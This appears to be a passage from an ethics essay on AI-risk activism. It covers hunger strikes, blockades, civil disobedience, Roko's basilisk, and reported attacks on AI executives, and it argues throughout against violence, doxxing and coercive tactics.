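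Campaigners can fairly criticize an executive who breaks a public promise to test a model before releasing it. Nearly everyone accepts that companies should keep such promises, and campaigners can quote his words without mentioning his family. But if they publish a junior engineer's home address and call him a murderer, they invade his privacy and abuse him. They probably haven't tried anything milder first, such as talking to him.

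The commenter's proposal offers employees a way back, but only after months of despair. It also treats the head of a company much like a stranger who defends the company online, which can't be proportionate to what each has done. And it enforces a norm against building advanced AI at all. Many of its targets sincerely reject that norm because they think the risk is tiny, and if they are wrong, shaming won't show them why.

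Another problem with online shaming is that nobody controls the total amount. If 10,000 people each post one mild rebuke, each may have acted reasonably, but the engineer still has to cope with all of them.

### Hunger strikes

A hunger striker puts pressure on other people by hurting himself. Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022. In September 2025, after leaving the group, he began a 30-day fast outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, living on vitamins and electrolytes. On the ninth day he told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that if Amodei wasn't willing to stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". Newspapers and websites covered the fast, but according to UnHerd, Anthropic did not respond. By February 2026 Reichstadter was awaiting trial over earlier protests at OpenAI and recruiting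 people to the cause.

His fast inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin his own outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if every other major company did. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

Elliot Callender, 22, began his own fast outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026. He objects to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each version is better at making the next. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. He would end it if Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or if it halted all its AI research and spent at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying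 for a treaty. He would also end it if governments ratified such a treaty, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to stop self-improvement research in the United States.

The other four conditions don't depend on anyone giving in. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he has set. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). On December 2, Pho reported that Callender was on his tenth day. None of his demands had been met by then. If Anthropic agrees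 to his demand for a warning, he plans to make the same demand of OpenAI.

A fast can be an appeal, meant to show people how seriously the striker takes the danger. Like Coxon's resignation, it is good evidence that the striker is sincere but little evidence of whether he is right. It can also be a threat, if the striker means that the company will have to answer for his suffering unless it does what he wants. Reichstadter's request for an explanation was closer to an appeal, because Amodei could have met it by talking to him without changing anything. Callender relies more openly on pressure. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days.

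This can be coercion even though Callender threatens nobody but himself. A man who tells his girlfriend that he will kill himself if she leaves is coercing her, because he uses her concern for him to take away a choice that is hers to make.

Mohandas Gandhi's fast of September 1932 is a harder case. The British government had planned separate electorates for Dalits, whom caste Hindus treated as untouchable, and Gandhi began a fast to the death in protest. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalits' most prominent leader, wanted the separate electorates but gave them up within days in return for more reserved seats. He regarded the fast as coercion, and had reason to fear that Hindus would attack Dalits if Gandhi died. Gandhi had written years earlier that a person should fast only to reform someone who loves him, and never to extort rights.

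Callender has a better complaint against Anthropic than the man has against his girlfriend. If he is right about the danger, the company is risking his life without his consent, and he is asking it to stop. Anthropic is also far more powerful than he is, and because he has promised to stop before his health gets too bad, his fast threatens it with embarrassment more than with a death. The fast therefore seems closer to a picket than to blackmail. But keeping that promise depends on his judgment after weeks without food. The ten Irish republican hunger strikers who died in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days, so a fast of more than 40 days would bring him close to that range.

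Anthropic should still decide about the warning on its merits. If it printed one because Callender was starving himself, it would have no good reason to refuse someone who starved himself to have it removed. The demand is fairly modest, since Anthropic has already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, and customers have at least as much interest in knowing.

Whether such fasts do any good is uncertain. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, an EA Forum post about the 2025 fast, thought it had no chance of coercing the company and little chance of reaching anyone who didn't already agree. He feared that other worried people would notice the striker and copy him, and he reported the post to the moderators. His doubt about reaching new people is out of date, because far more people have heard of AI risk since September 2026. His fear of imitation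 seems better founded, because Trazzi followed Reichstadter and Parker followed Callender. Another commenter thought people were too quick to call hunger strikes useless, but admitted that research on ordinary protests might not apply to them.

A hunger strike with a 1% chance of killing the striker would save more lives in expectation than it took if it lowered the risk of extinction by just one in 500 billion. Nobody could detect a reduction that small, so this calculation could be used to justify almost any hunger strike by a person who felt hopeful about it. People who are hungry, frightened and surrounded by admirers are also badly placed to estimate the reduction. Any plausible limit on the sacrifice morality can require rules out a duty to fast, and friends who think the striker has misjudged the case for fasting should tell him so instead of helping to publicize the strike.

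### Pressure on members

Campaigns can put far more pressure on their own members than on any company. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, had quit his job and was living on the street when he took a priest's advice to look for a community. In June 2025 he joined Stop AI and moved into a house with its three core members, none of whom had a day job. In KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), he says that they fought, partly because they were under so much stress, and that not seeing progress could be "very scary and very depressing." Hall says his Catholic faith keeps him hopeful. He later became the group's leader.

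Hall doesn't say that anyone pressed him to stay. But a person who lives with fellow campaigners, works only on the campaign and has no other friends nearby would risk losing her home, work and friends by saying she now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She might keep her doubts to herself, like the East Germans Kuran described.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that heavy demands can strengthen a group because they put off people who are only half committed and leave the rest with fewer friends and opportunities elsewhere. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested a related idea on 83 American communes, most of them from the 19th century. Communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular. If AI campaigns resemble the secular communes, asking members to give up everything may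 wear them out without helping the campaign last.

Friends of Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, told reporters that he was under great stress and consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. According to UnHerd, he disappeared in November 2025, after hitting Hall in a dispute over the group's message and money and being expelled from the group. He was still missing three months later. Wynd Kaufmyn, another member, said she could tell he was very depressed and that she had wanted to help, but he was always guarded. These recollections from people close to the events can't establish what caused his distress. An adviser to the group publicly urged campaigners to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027.

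Research on other movements is better, though still limited. Chen and Gorski (2015), in *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, interviewed 22 activists who had burned out. Many described a "culture of martyrdom" in which people felt guilty about resting and couldn't admit they were struggling. Because the study included only activists who had burned out, it can't show how common this is.

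Guilt can also be a poor way to motivate people. A volunteer who campaigns for 60 hours a week and burns out after six months gives about 1,560 hours. One who gives four hours a week for ten years gives 2,080, and probably keeps her job and her friends. The comparison changes if superintelligence is two years away, because the steady volunteer will have given 416 hours by then. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have the strongest reason to exhaust themselves, but they will also be worst off if it arrives later than they expect.

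This matters most for the young. When Dazed asked whether more people might risk their health or their freedom, Trazzi replied "That's the goal", then addressed readers aged 16 and 18. A 17-year-old is easier to impress than Ruth and has more to lose. If she leaves school because a campaigner she admires told her the world will end by 2030, and it doesn't, his mistake will have seriously harmed her prospects. Recruiters should encourage her to finish school and should never ask her to fast or get arrested.

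Fear of a global disaster can affect young people even if they never join a campaign. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People*. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Most evidence of distress caused by fear of AI still comes from personal accounts.

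Joining a movement may also help. In a survey of 284 American students, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that severe climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression among those who took no part in collective action, but not clearly among those who did. Acting with others may have protected them, or depressed students may have been less able to take part. Since Kirchner's disappearance, members of Extinction Rebellion have been teaching Stop AI their practice of mutual care, and Stop AI has talked more about jobs and surveillance and less about doom. Hall thinks people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

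A campaign can make leaving easier for members, for instance by giving every role an end date, as PauseAI does with its three-month volunteer roles. Ruth could learn a lot about a local group by asking what happened to the last person who quit. If the other members still invite him to dinner, she can probably join without much worry.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an extreme example of this pressure on LessWrong. He argued that a superintelligence that wanted to help humanity would wish people had built it sooner, since people die each day that it doesn't exist. It might therefore punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, perhaps by torturing a simulated copy of that person. If people today expected this, they would start helping. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a look, because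 it threatens only people who have heard of it. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years, though he later said that he had never believed the argument. Some readers reported real distress, but the evidence for this is again only personal accounts.

The threat isn't very credible. Once the machine existed, torturing people couldn't make it exist any earlier. Defenders of the argument reply that the machine might punish people anyway, because it would want to be the kind of agent whose threats people had taken seriously. But nobody today can check what a future machine will do, and the machine gains nothing from a threat that people ignore. One can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes people for having built it recklessly. As with Pascal's mugger, a person can always invent a worse punishment to make up for a lower probability.

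Even if the threat were credible, it would not create a duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a bank clerk who handed money to a gunman was obliged to do it but had no obligation to. She had an excellent reason to comply, because she wanted to stay alive, but she would not have wronged him by refusing or by giving him a bag of blank paper. Ben is in a similar position when he sees Ruth's list on the wall. The list gives him a reason to phone his representative, but if he had no duty to call before she put it up, he has none now.

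A threat can affect what a person ought to do if carrying it out would harm someone else. If the gunman aims at a customer, the clerk may have a duty to hand over the money, because she owes it to the customer to save his life when it requires so little of her. Ruth's possible duty to campaign is similar, because she would owe it to the people AI might kill, whatever happens to her if she refuses.

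If the gunman orders the clerk to shoot the customer, she ought to refuse, even though he may shoot her instead. Ruth faces a similar choice. To save herself from the basilisk's punishment, she would have to help build a machine that she thinks has a 10% chance of ending humanity.

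## Proportionality, lawbreaking and violence

Ruth could also try to obstruct AI companies. Members of Stop AI have chained an office door shut, and in April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Philosophers of self-defence and war have proposed conditions for harming some people to protect others. These conditions help explain why a blockade can be defensible and a firebombing can't, even if the danger from AI is as great as campaigners fear.

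### Four tests for causing harm

Suppose a man with a knife lunges at Ruth's assistant, and Ruth can stop him by breaking his arm. Proportionality requires that the harm an act does not be excessive relative to the good it can be expected to do. Breaking his arm would be proportionate to saving a life, but not to preventing the theft of cough sweets. The harm must also be necessary, so if Ruth could protect her assistant just as well by locking a door, she should do that instead. She also needs a reasonable chance of success, so she may not break his arm if that would do nothing to stop the attack. Finally, anyone she harms must be liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost their usual right against it through their own conduct. Ruth may not shove a waiting customer onto the knife, because the customer has done nothing wrong.

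The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), distinguishes harm to people who are liable to it from harm to bystanders. Ruth may break the attacker's arm to save her assistant from a serious wound, but she would need to prevent something much worse to justify breaking the arm of the customer, who is a bystander.

People who think AI could kill everyone can easily show that the stakes are large, but that helps with only part of what they would need to show to justify lawbreaking or violence.

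| Test | What it requires | What larger stakes change |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The harm isn't excessive for the good people can expect | They increase the expected good if the act lowers the risk, and the expected harm if it raises the risk |
| Necessity | No less harmful act would do as well | Nothing, unless the more harmful act is likelier to work |
| Success | The act has a reasonable chance of working | They may justify accepting a lower chance, but can't create one |
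| Liability | The person harmed has lost the right not to suffer it | They don't make anyone responsible who wasn't already |

Suppose again that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 4%, and that an attack on an AI executive would make governments one percentage point less likely to sign it. The attack would raise the risk by 0.06 percentage points, which is 4.8 million deaths in expectation, and that number would double if twice as many lives were at stake.

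### Blockades and the necessity defence

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

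Wynd Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that she had subpoenaed Altman to testify about the danger. A court quashed the subpoena, but she hoped to issue it again.

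The legal defence of necessity resembles the philosophers' tests. In California, a defendant has to show, roughly, that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent, and reasonably believed that her act was necessary. A prosecutor could accept that AI might kill everyone and still win by showing that the defendant could have protested legally on the sidewalk.

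American courts have usually been unsympathetic to protesters who argue that necessity excused their lawbreaking. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against people who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to protest American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse breaking a law that isn't itself the target of the protest, partly because protesters can always ask Congress to act. That ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, and a few judges elsewhere have been more receptive. In 2019 a Washington State appeals court overturned a climate activist's conviction because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity.

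The jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors weren't persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. They apparently heard some version of her argument, but a judge can let a defendant explain her motives without telling the jury that necessity is a defence. She faced up to a year in jail. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gives her sentence as 14 days minus time already served, which left about a week.

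A jury's verdict can be legally correct without settling whether she acted wrongly. The blockade took place on a Saturday and probably did OpenAI very little harm. The worst part was chaining the door, because people inside might have needed to escape a fire, and the protesters could have made the same point by sitting in front of an unlocked door. Some of the people they inconvenienced may have been guards or cleaners, who have little responsibility for what OpenAI builds, but a short delay is a small imposition on anyone.

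It is harder to say whether the lawbreaking was necessary. A legal protest on the sidewalk might have attracted much less attention. Only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to Stop AI's press conference before the trial. When Kaufmyn went to jail, news sites in several countries covered it, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) put her appeal to the heads of AI companies in its headline. So her willingness to go to jail probably did help her "sound the alarm", as she put it. But it did nothing to stop OpenAI's work, and nobody has shown that it persuaded a legislator.

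Other protesters have followed. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before the police removed them. The arrests outside Anthropic's headquarters came on November 19. Whether such protests are proportionate depends on details like how long they last and whom they obstruct. Keeping lobbyists from their desks for an afternoon does so little harm that even a modest chance of informing the public could justify it. Blocking a road that ambulances use would be harder to justify.

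None of this gives Ruth a duty to join them. She has lawful options she hasn't tried, and she could lose her licence, a risk that a retired teacher doesn't face.

### When disobedience is justified

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of justified civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His account applies to mostly just societies with working elections. He saw civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent appeal to the majority's sense of justice, by people who show their respect for law in general by accepting the punishment. He thought it was normally justified under three conditions. The protesters should be opposing a substantial and clear injustice. They should already have made normal political appeals in good faith, without success. And if many groups have equally good grounds to disobey, they should limit their disobedience so that together they don't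 cause a breakdown in respect for the law.

Kaufmyn acted openly and said she was willing to accept the consequences. Pleading necessity is consistent with this, since she can argue that she did right and still accept jail if she loses. The requirement of a clear injustice is harder to meet. Rawls had in mind cases such as denying a minority the vote, in which anyone can see that the state is violating a principle most citizens accept, whereas the danger from AI depends on disputed predictions. Stop AI could reply that the injustice is already visible, because companies are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. This is a good reply if the risk is 10%, but companies wouldn't need consent to impose a risk of one in a billion.

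It is also debatable whether campaigners meet Rawls's condition that normal appeals have failed. They have warned for years without getting a treaty, but most of the public attention is very recent. Rawls wouldn't want people to conclude that politics has failed a few months after politicians started listening. The condition was easier to meet in February 2025, when few were listening.

Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's account is too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the principles people use to explain why citizens should obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue others from danger, can also require them to resist injustice, and that this resistance may sometimes be secret, evasive or offensive. Someone who hides a refugee from deportation can't do it publicly, and turning herself in would be pointless. Delmas would therefore not fault an AI company employee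 who leaked a safety report for doing so anonymously and trying to avoid punishment.

Holdo similarly writes of a responsibility to disrupt, citing the political theorist Clarissa Hayward's view that disruptive protests make people confront things they would rather not know. He says scholars of democracy agree that protest is indispensable. They may well agree about protest in general, but that doesn't justify any particular blockade or show that every citizen has a duty to protest.

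Delmas takes a broader view than Rawls of who must be told and who must be punished, but she still asks people to respect others' basic interests, including life and bodily safety, and to choose the least harmful feasible course. She doesn't rule out all violence, but an attack on an AI researcher couldn't meet these conditions.

### Threats and attacks

Most campaigners are far from using violence. Pho describes a gap between how urgent they say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures of any kind. But two cases have alarmed the companies and the campaigns.

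When Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner in November 2025, it said he had renounced nonviolence and that it had told the police it feared he might hurt people at AI companies. Before he disappeared, the San Francisco police warned that he could be a violent threat to OpenAI. When Gazetteer SF asked Kaufmyn about him before her trial, she turned to Stop AI's livestream camera and begged him to get in touch.

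On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he threw the device over a fence, later threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. At a July 8 hearing, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers weren't asking for it at that stage. His preliminary hearing,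 at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was due on August 19.

That same month, someone fired shots into the house of a local councilman who had supported a data centre, though it was unclear whether AI was the motive.

Campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman immediately. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* also responds to the claim that the suspect was one of its activists. It says he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events, and PauseAI banned him after the attack.

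Stop AI has always had a policy of nonviolence toward both people and property. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reported secondhand that Stop AI and PauseAI had both rejected the suspect's open interest in violence, but PauseAI's own account is milder.

PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make attacks less likely, because frightened people otherwise end up alone, with nobody to restrain them or give them something useful to do. Neither case can prove this, since Kirchner was a leading member of a nonviolent group and the suspect had at least visited another. But Kirchner's colleagues noticed that he had changed and told the police, and an isolated person might have had nobody close enough to do that.

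### From belief to violence

Critics sometimes tell campaigners that if they really thought AI could kill everyone, they would be attacking AI companies. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI is likely to kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Violence against people who build AI, or against their property, would make this less likely.
3. No peaceful method would do as well.
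4. People may use violence against a few if that is the only way to save billions.
5. So anyone who accepts the first premise should support violence.

Some critics conclude that believers are dangerous, and others that they are insincere. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes a third group, who infer that the danger can't be real because believing in it might lead to violence. As he says, this is a mistake, because whether a machine can kill people doesn't depend on how anyone might react to learning that it can.

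Only the first premise is about the danger from AI, so a person can believe it and reject the rest. People with other alarming beliefs often do the same. Someone who thinks abortion is murder believes that doctors kill enormous numbers of children, and many vegans think animal farming is an atrocity, but very few people in either group attack anyone. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for treaties, and Yudkowsky points out that they didn't assault the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

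### Whether violence could prevent anything

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the second premise. He thinks that stopping one person or company would only bring delay, because others would carry on. He asks critics whether a headline reporting his arrest for attacking an AI company would convince them that nobody will ever build a superintelligence. He also compares violence to a parent killing puppies because a child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

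A commenter thought this comparison wouldn't persuade the people who most need to hear it. Someone who attacks an AI executive presumably believes the executive is helping to cause the danger, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggested instead the example of a man who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers still wouldn't help his daughter.

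David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, stresses that violence would make things worse. He expects it to discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. He also thinks governments would start to treat AI as a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder. When Kirchner disappeared, Krueger phoned AI companies to warn their security teams.

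*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many other ways violence could increase the risk. Frightened executives might hurry to finish a powerful system. Companies might cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats, and cautious researchers might leave the field. China's government might refuse to deal with anyone connected with the movement. These are guesses, and some are less convincing than others. An executive who fears for his life, for example, might resign instead. A commenter complained that people who favour violence would be unlikely to come forward and correct any mistakes. But several of the guesses concern things a treaty would need, such as trust between governments, so only a few have to be right for violence to do great harm.

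This argument matters more for Ruth than Yudkowsky's does, because at 10% even a delay could be worthwhile. She can reject violence because it would probably make governments less likely to use the extra time well, and because it would be wrong for other reasons.

The third premise has also become less plausible since September 2026, because no attack has produced a response comparable to the one that followed Coxon's peaceful resignation.

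### Laws and firebombs

Critics often reply that Yudkowsky supports violence too, because he wants governments to enforce a ban on superintelligence. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He admits that a ban relies on force, but he thinks lawful force is different because people can predict and avoid it. A taxpayer knows that she won't go to jail if she pays. Altman could likewise avoid punishment under a ban by not building a superintelligence, but he can't know how to avoid an attack by a stranger with a Molotov cocktail.

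Most people see this difference and feel safer with someone who campaigns for a law than with someone who calls for attacks. But another commenter objected that predictability isn't the same as being part of the state. Governments can use force capriciously, and in the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to be defending established rules that the king had broken. The historical point is fair, but it doesn't justify attacking an AI company in a country with elections and courts, because the attacker is enforcing a rule that he made up and that nobody else had a chance to vote on.

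Lawful force also has to pass the four tests. Yudkowsky would accept a conventional strike on a data centre in North Korea if diplomacy had failed, even though the country has nuclear weapons, because he doubts it would use them in response. Suppose the strike had a 2% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people. The expected death toll would be 20 million, so the strike would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points to save more people than it killed. Yudkowsky would expect a far larger reduction, while someone who thought the data centre harmless would regard the strike as an appalling gamble. Announcing the rule in advance gives everyone a chance to avoid having to choose whether to strike, but it doesn't make the strike proportionate.

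### "It would not work" and other reasons

Many people were uneasy that Yudkowsky said so much about whether violence would work, because an objection based on effectiveness doesn't rule out violence that would succeed. Some readers asked whether campaigners would support terrorism if it worked.

Yudkowsky argues this way because it might persuade someone who has stopped caring about morality. He denied that he would approve of violence if it worked, and referred people to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. A simpler answer is that people have a right not to be killed or burned in their homes. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, even if nobody would find out, because the visitor's life does not belong to the surgeon.

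A critic could object that the visitor is innocent, while the campaigners believe the head of an AI company is endangering everyone. McMahan thinks a person can become liable to harm, losing the right not to be harmed, by being responsible for an unjust threat, but only if harming him would help to prevent it. If someone else would take over an executive's job the next day, attacking him wouldn't prevent the threat, so he keeps his right. On this view, violence wrongs the victim partly because it wouldn't work. Other philosophers agree that useless violence against a guilty person is wrong, but for a different reason. An attack on a house also endangers the family, guards and neighbours, who aren't responsible for AI.

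Many philosophers who believe in rights think rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. This is the most plausible version of the fourth premise, and the number of people AI might kill is certainly large enough. But the exception only covers acts that are the last way to save those people, and nobody planning an attack on an AI company can reasonably claim to know that the attack meets this condition. Ruth would have to be confident that the catastrophe was coming, that the attack would prevent it and that nothing peaceful could, and she thinks the catastrophe is only 10% likely.

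People also have reason to distrust anyone's answer to these questions, including their own. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that people evolved to deceive themselves about power, so they can sincerely feel that breaking the rules is for everyone's good when it mostly serves them. Someone who is persuaded by an argument for killing should therefore suspect that their thinking has gone wrong, because many more people have been persuaded by such arguments than have been right. This is especially true of anyone who is exhausted, isolated or ill, since illness can damage the judgment needed to notice it.

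The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of people deciding for themselves whether to attack. Suppose 100,000 people fear AI, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would save the world. If they all act on their own judgment, there will be about ten attacks, even though about 99,990 people with the same fear decided against attacking. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and they suggest that people should often hold back when others who share their aims have chosen not to act.

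The same reasoning applies more strongly to killing than to marches, though one could use it to discourage every unpopular act. Someone who marches for a mistaken cause can stop and apologise, but doing so after killing for one wouldn't reverse the deaths.

### The evidence on nonviolence

Campaigners often cite research suggesting that peaceful movements succeed more often than violent ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The article that first presented their results reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think peaceful campaigns do better largely because many more people are willing to join them. Chenoweth later found that both kinds had become less successful, with under 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeding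 since 2010.

These were mass campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence. A movement that wants a treaty on AI needs laws from governments it isn't trying to remove, and it might persuade them with fewer people. Comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns could also be misleading if people tend to choose violence when their cause is already nearly hopeless. The research is still relevant to Ruth, because a movement that depends on broad support will lose some of it if parents are afraid to bring their children to a march.

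Experiments offer more direct evidence about public opinion. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined studies in which people read about real or invented protests and then said how much they supported the cause. Nonviolent protests increased support by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protests had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero. So the experiments show that violent protests miss a chance to win support, but not that they reduce it. A commenter who had reviewed the research similarly gave an 80% chance that violent protests don't work but only a 40% chance that they backfire. Another objected that readers' reactions to a news report can't measure the effect of intimidation, which is one way violent groups get what they want. But intimidating one company's staff wouldn't stop its rivals from continuing their work.

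Evidence from American protests in the 1960s suggests that political violence can backfire. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent protests, especially when the authorities attacked the protesters, moved news coverage and public opinion towards civil rights. He estimated that the violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 presidential election. Those protests involved large crowds in many cities, so a single attack may have a different effect.

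A radical faction may also help or harm the moderates in its movement, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as more militant groups became prominent. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that describing a faction with radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate one, which looked reasonable by comparison. But Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns and found no general benefit from having an armed group on the same side, and some evidence that it reduced participation.

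For blockades, the most relevant study is probably Markus Ostarek and colleagues' (2024) survey of the same people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a British motorway for several days in November 2022. Those who became more aware of the protests also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Stop AI's blockades are disruptive but don't injure anyone, so they might help PauseAI in the same way. However, the study didn't randomly assign people to hear about the protests, and it measured support for an organisation, which is easier to win than a change in the law.

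None of these findings is a good reason to welcome attacks. People may not distinguish a violent faction from mainstream campaigners, although a commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* suggested that such a faction could keep itself separate, as some extreme environmentalists have. After the attack on Altman, for example, some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist on the basis of 34 chat messages. Even if violence did make moderates look reasonable, they would be benefiting from someone's injuries, and they would be responsible for those injuries if they had planned or encouraged the violence.

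### Whether warnings carry blame

Some critics blamed the attack on people who warn that AI could kill everyone, arguing that if enough people hear such a warning, one will eventually react violently. This prediction may be true. If a warning reaches 100 million people and one in 50 million responds with an attack, there will be two attacks.

People can foresee that many warnings they ought to give might lead someone to violence. A journalist who reports that a factory is poisoning a river knows that someone might assault its owner. She should still publish, because the townspeople need to know and anyone who attacks the owner is responsible for doing so. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that society shouldn't let the possible reactions of a disturbed person decide what others may discuss. He thinks a movement's leaders have a duty to ask their followers to stay peaceful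 but can't be expected to succeed every time.

How a speaker gives a warning matters too. John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Similarly, since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to cause lawless action almost immediately and are likely to succeed. Speech can be morally wrong even when it is legal. For example, publishing an executive's home address is reckless and invades his privacy, even if no prosecutor could charge the campaigner.

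Metaphors of self-defence are a less obvious risk. Before Kaufmyn's trial, Krueger said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging people to take nonviolent action, and the metaphor conveys that nobody consented to the danger. But most people think that someone with a gun to his head is justified in shooting back, so a listener could conclude that violence is justified, which Krueger rejects. "They are gambling with our lives, and we need a law to stop them" makes the same complaint and directs people toward a legal remedy.

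Those who taunt campaigners for not being violent deserve at least as much blame. Yudkowsky says some supporters of faster AI development have openly tried to goad people into attacks, though he adds that most don't. He advises young people who fear AI to notice that these opponents expect to benefit from violence. According to commenters on his essay, the criminal complaint in the Altman case says the attacker wanted to prove his sincerity. If so, telling a person in that state of mind "you would attack them if you really believed it" is about the worst thing anyone could do.

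Ruth can keep telling people that she thinks the risk is 10%, but she should say clearly that she opposes violence and avoid implying that only violence can help. If someone in her local group began to talk about hurting people at an AI company, she would have a much stronger duty to warn than she has about AI itself, because the danger would be close, the potential victims would be identifiable, and she might be one of the few people who knew. She should tell the police that day, even if the person was a friend and she thought he was probably only talking.
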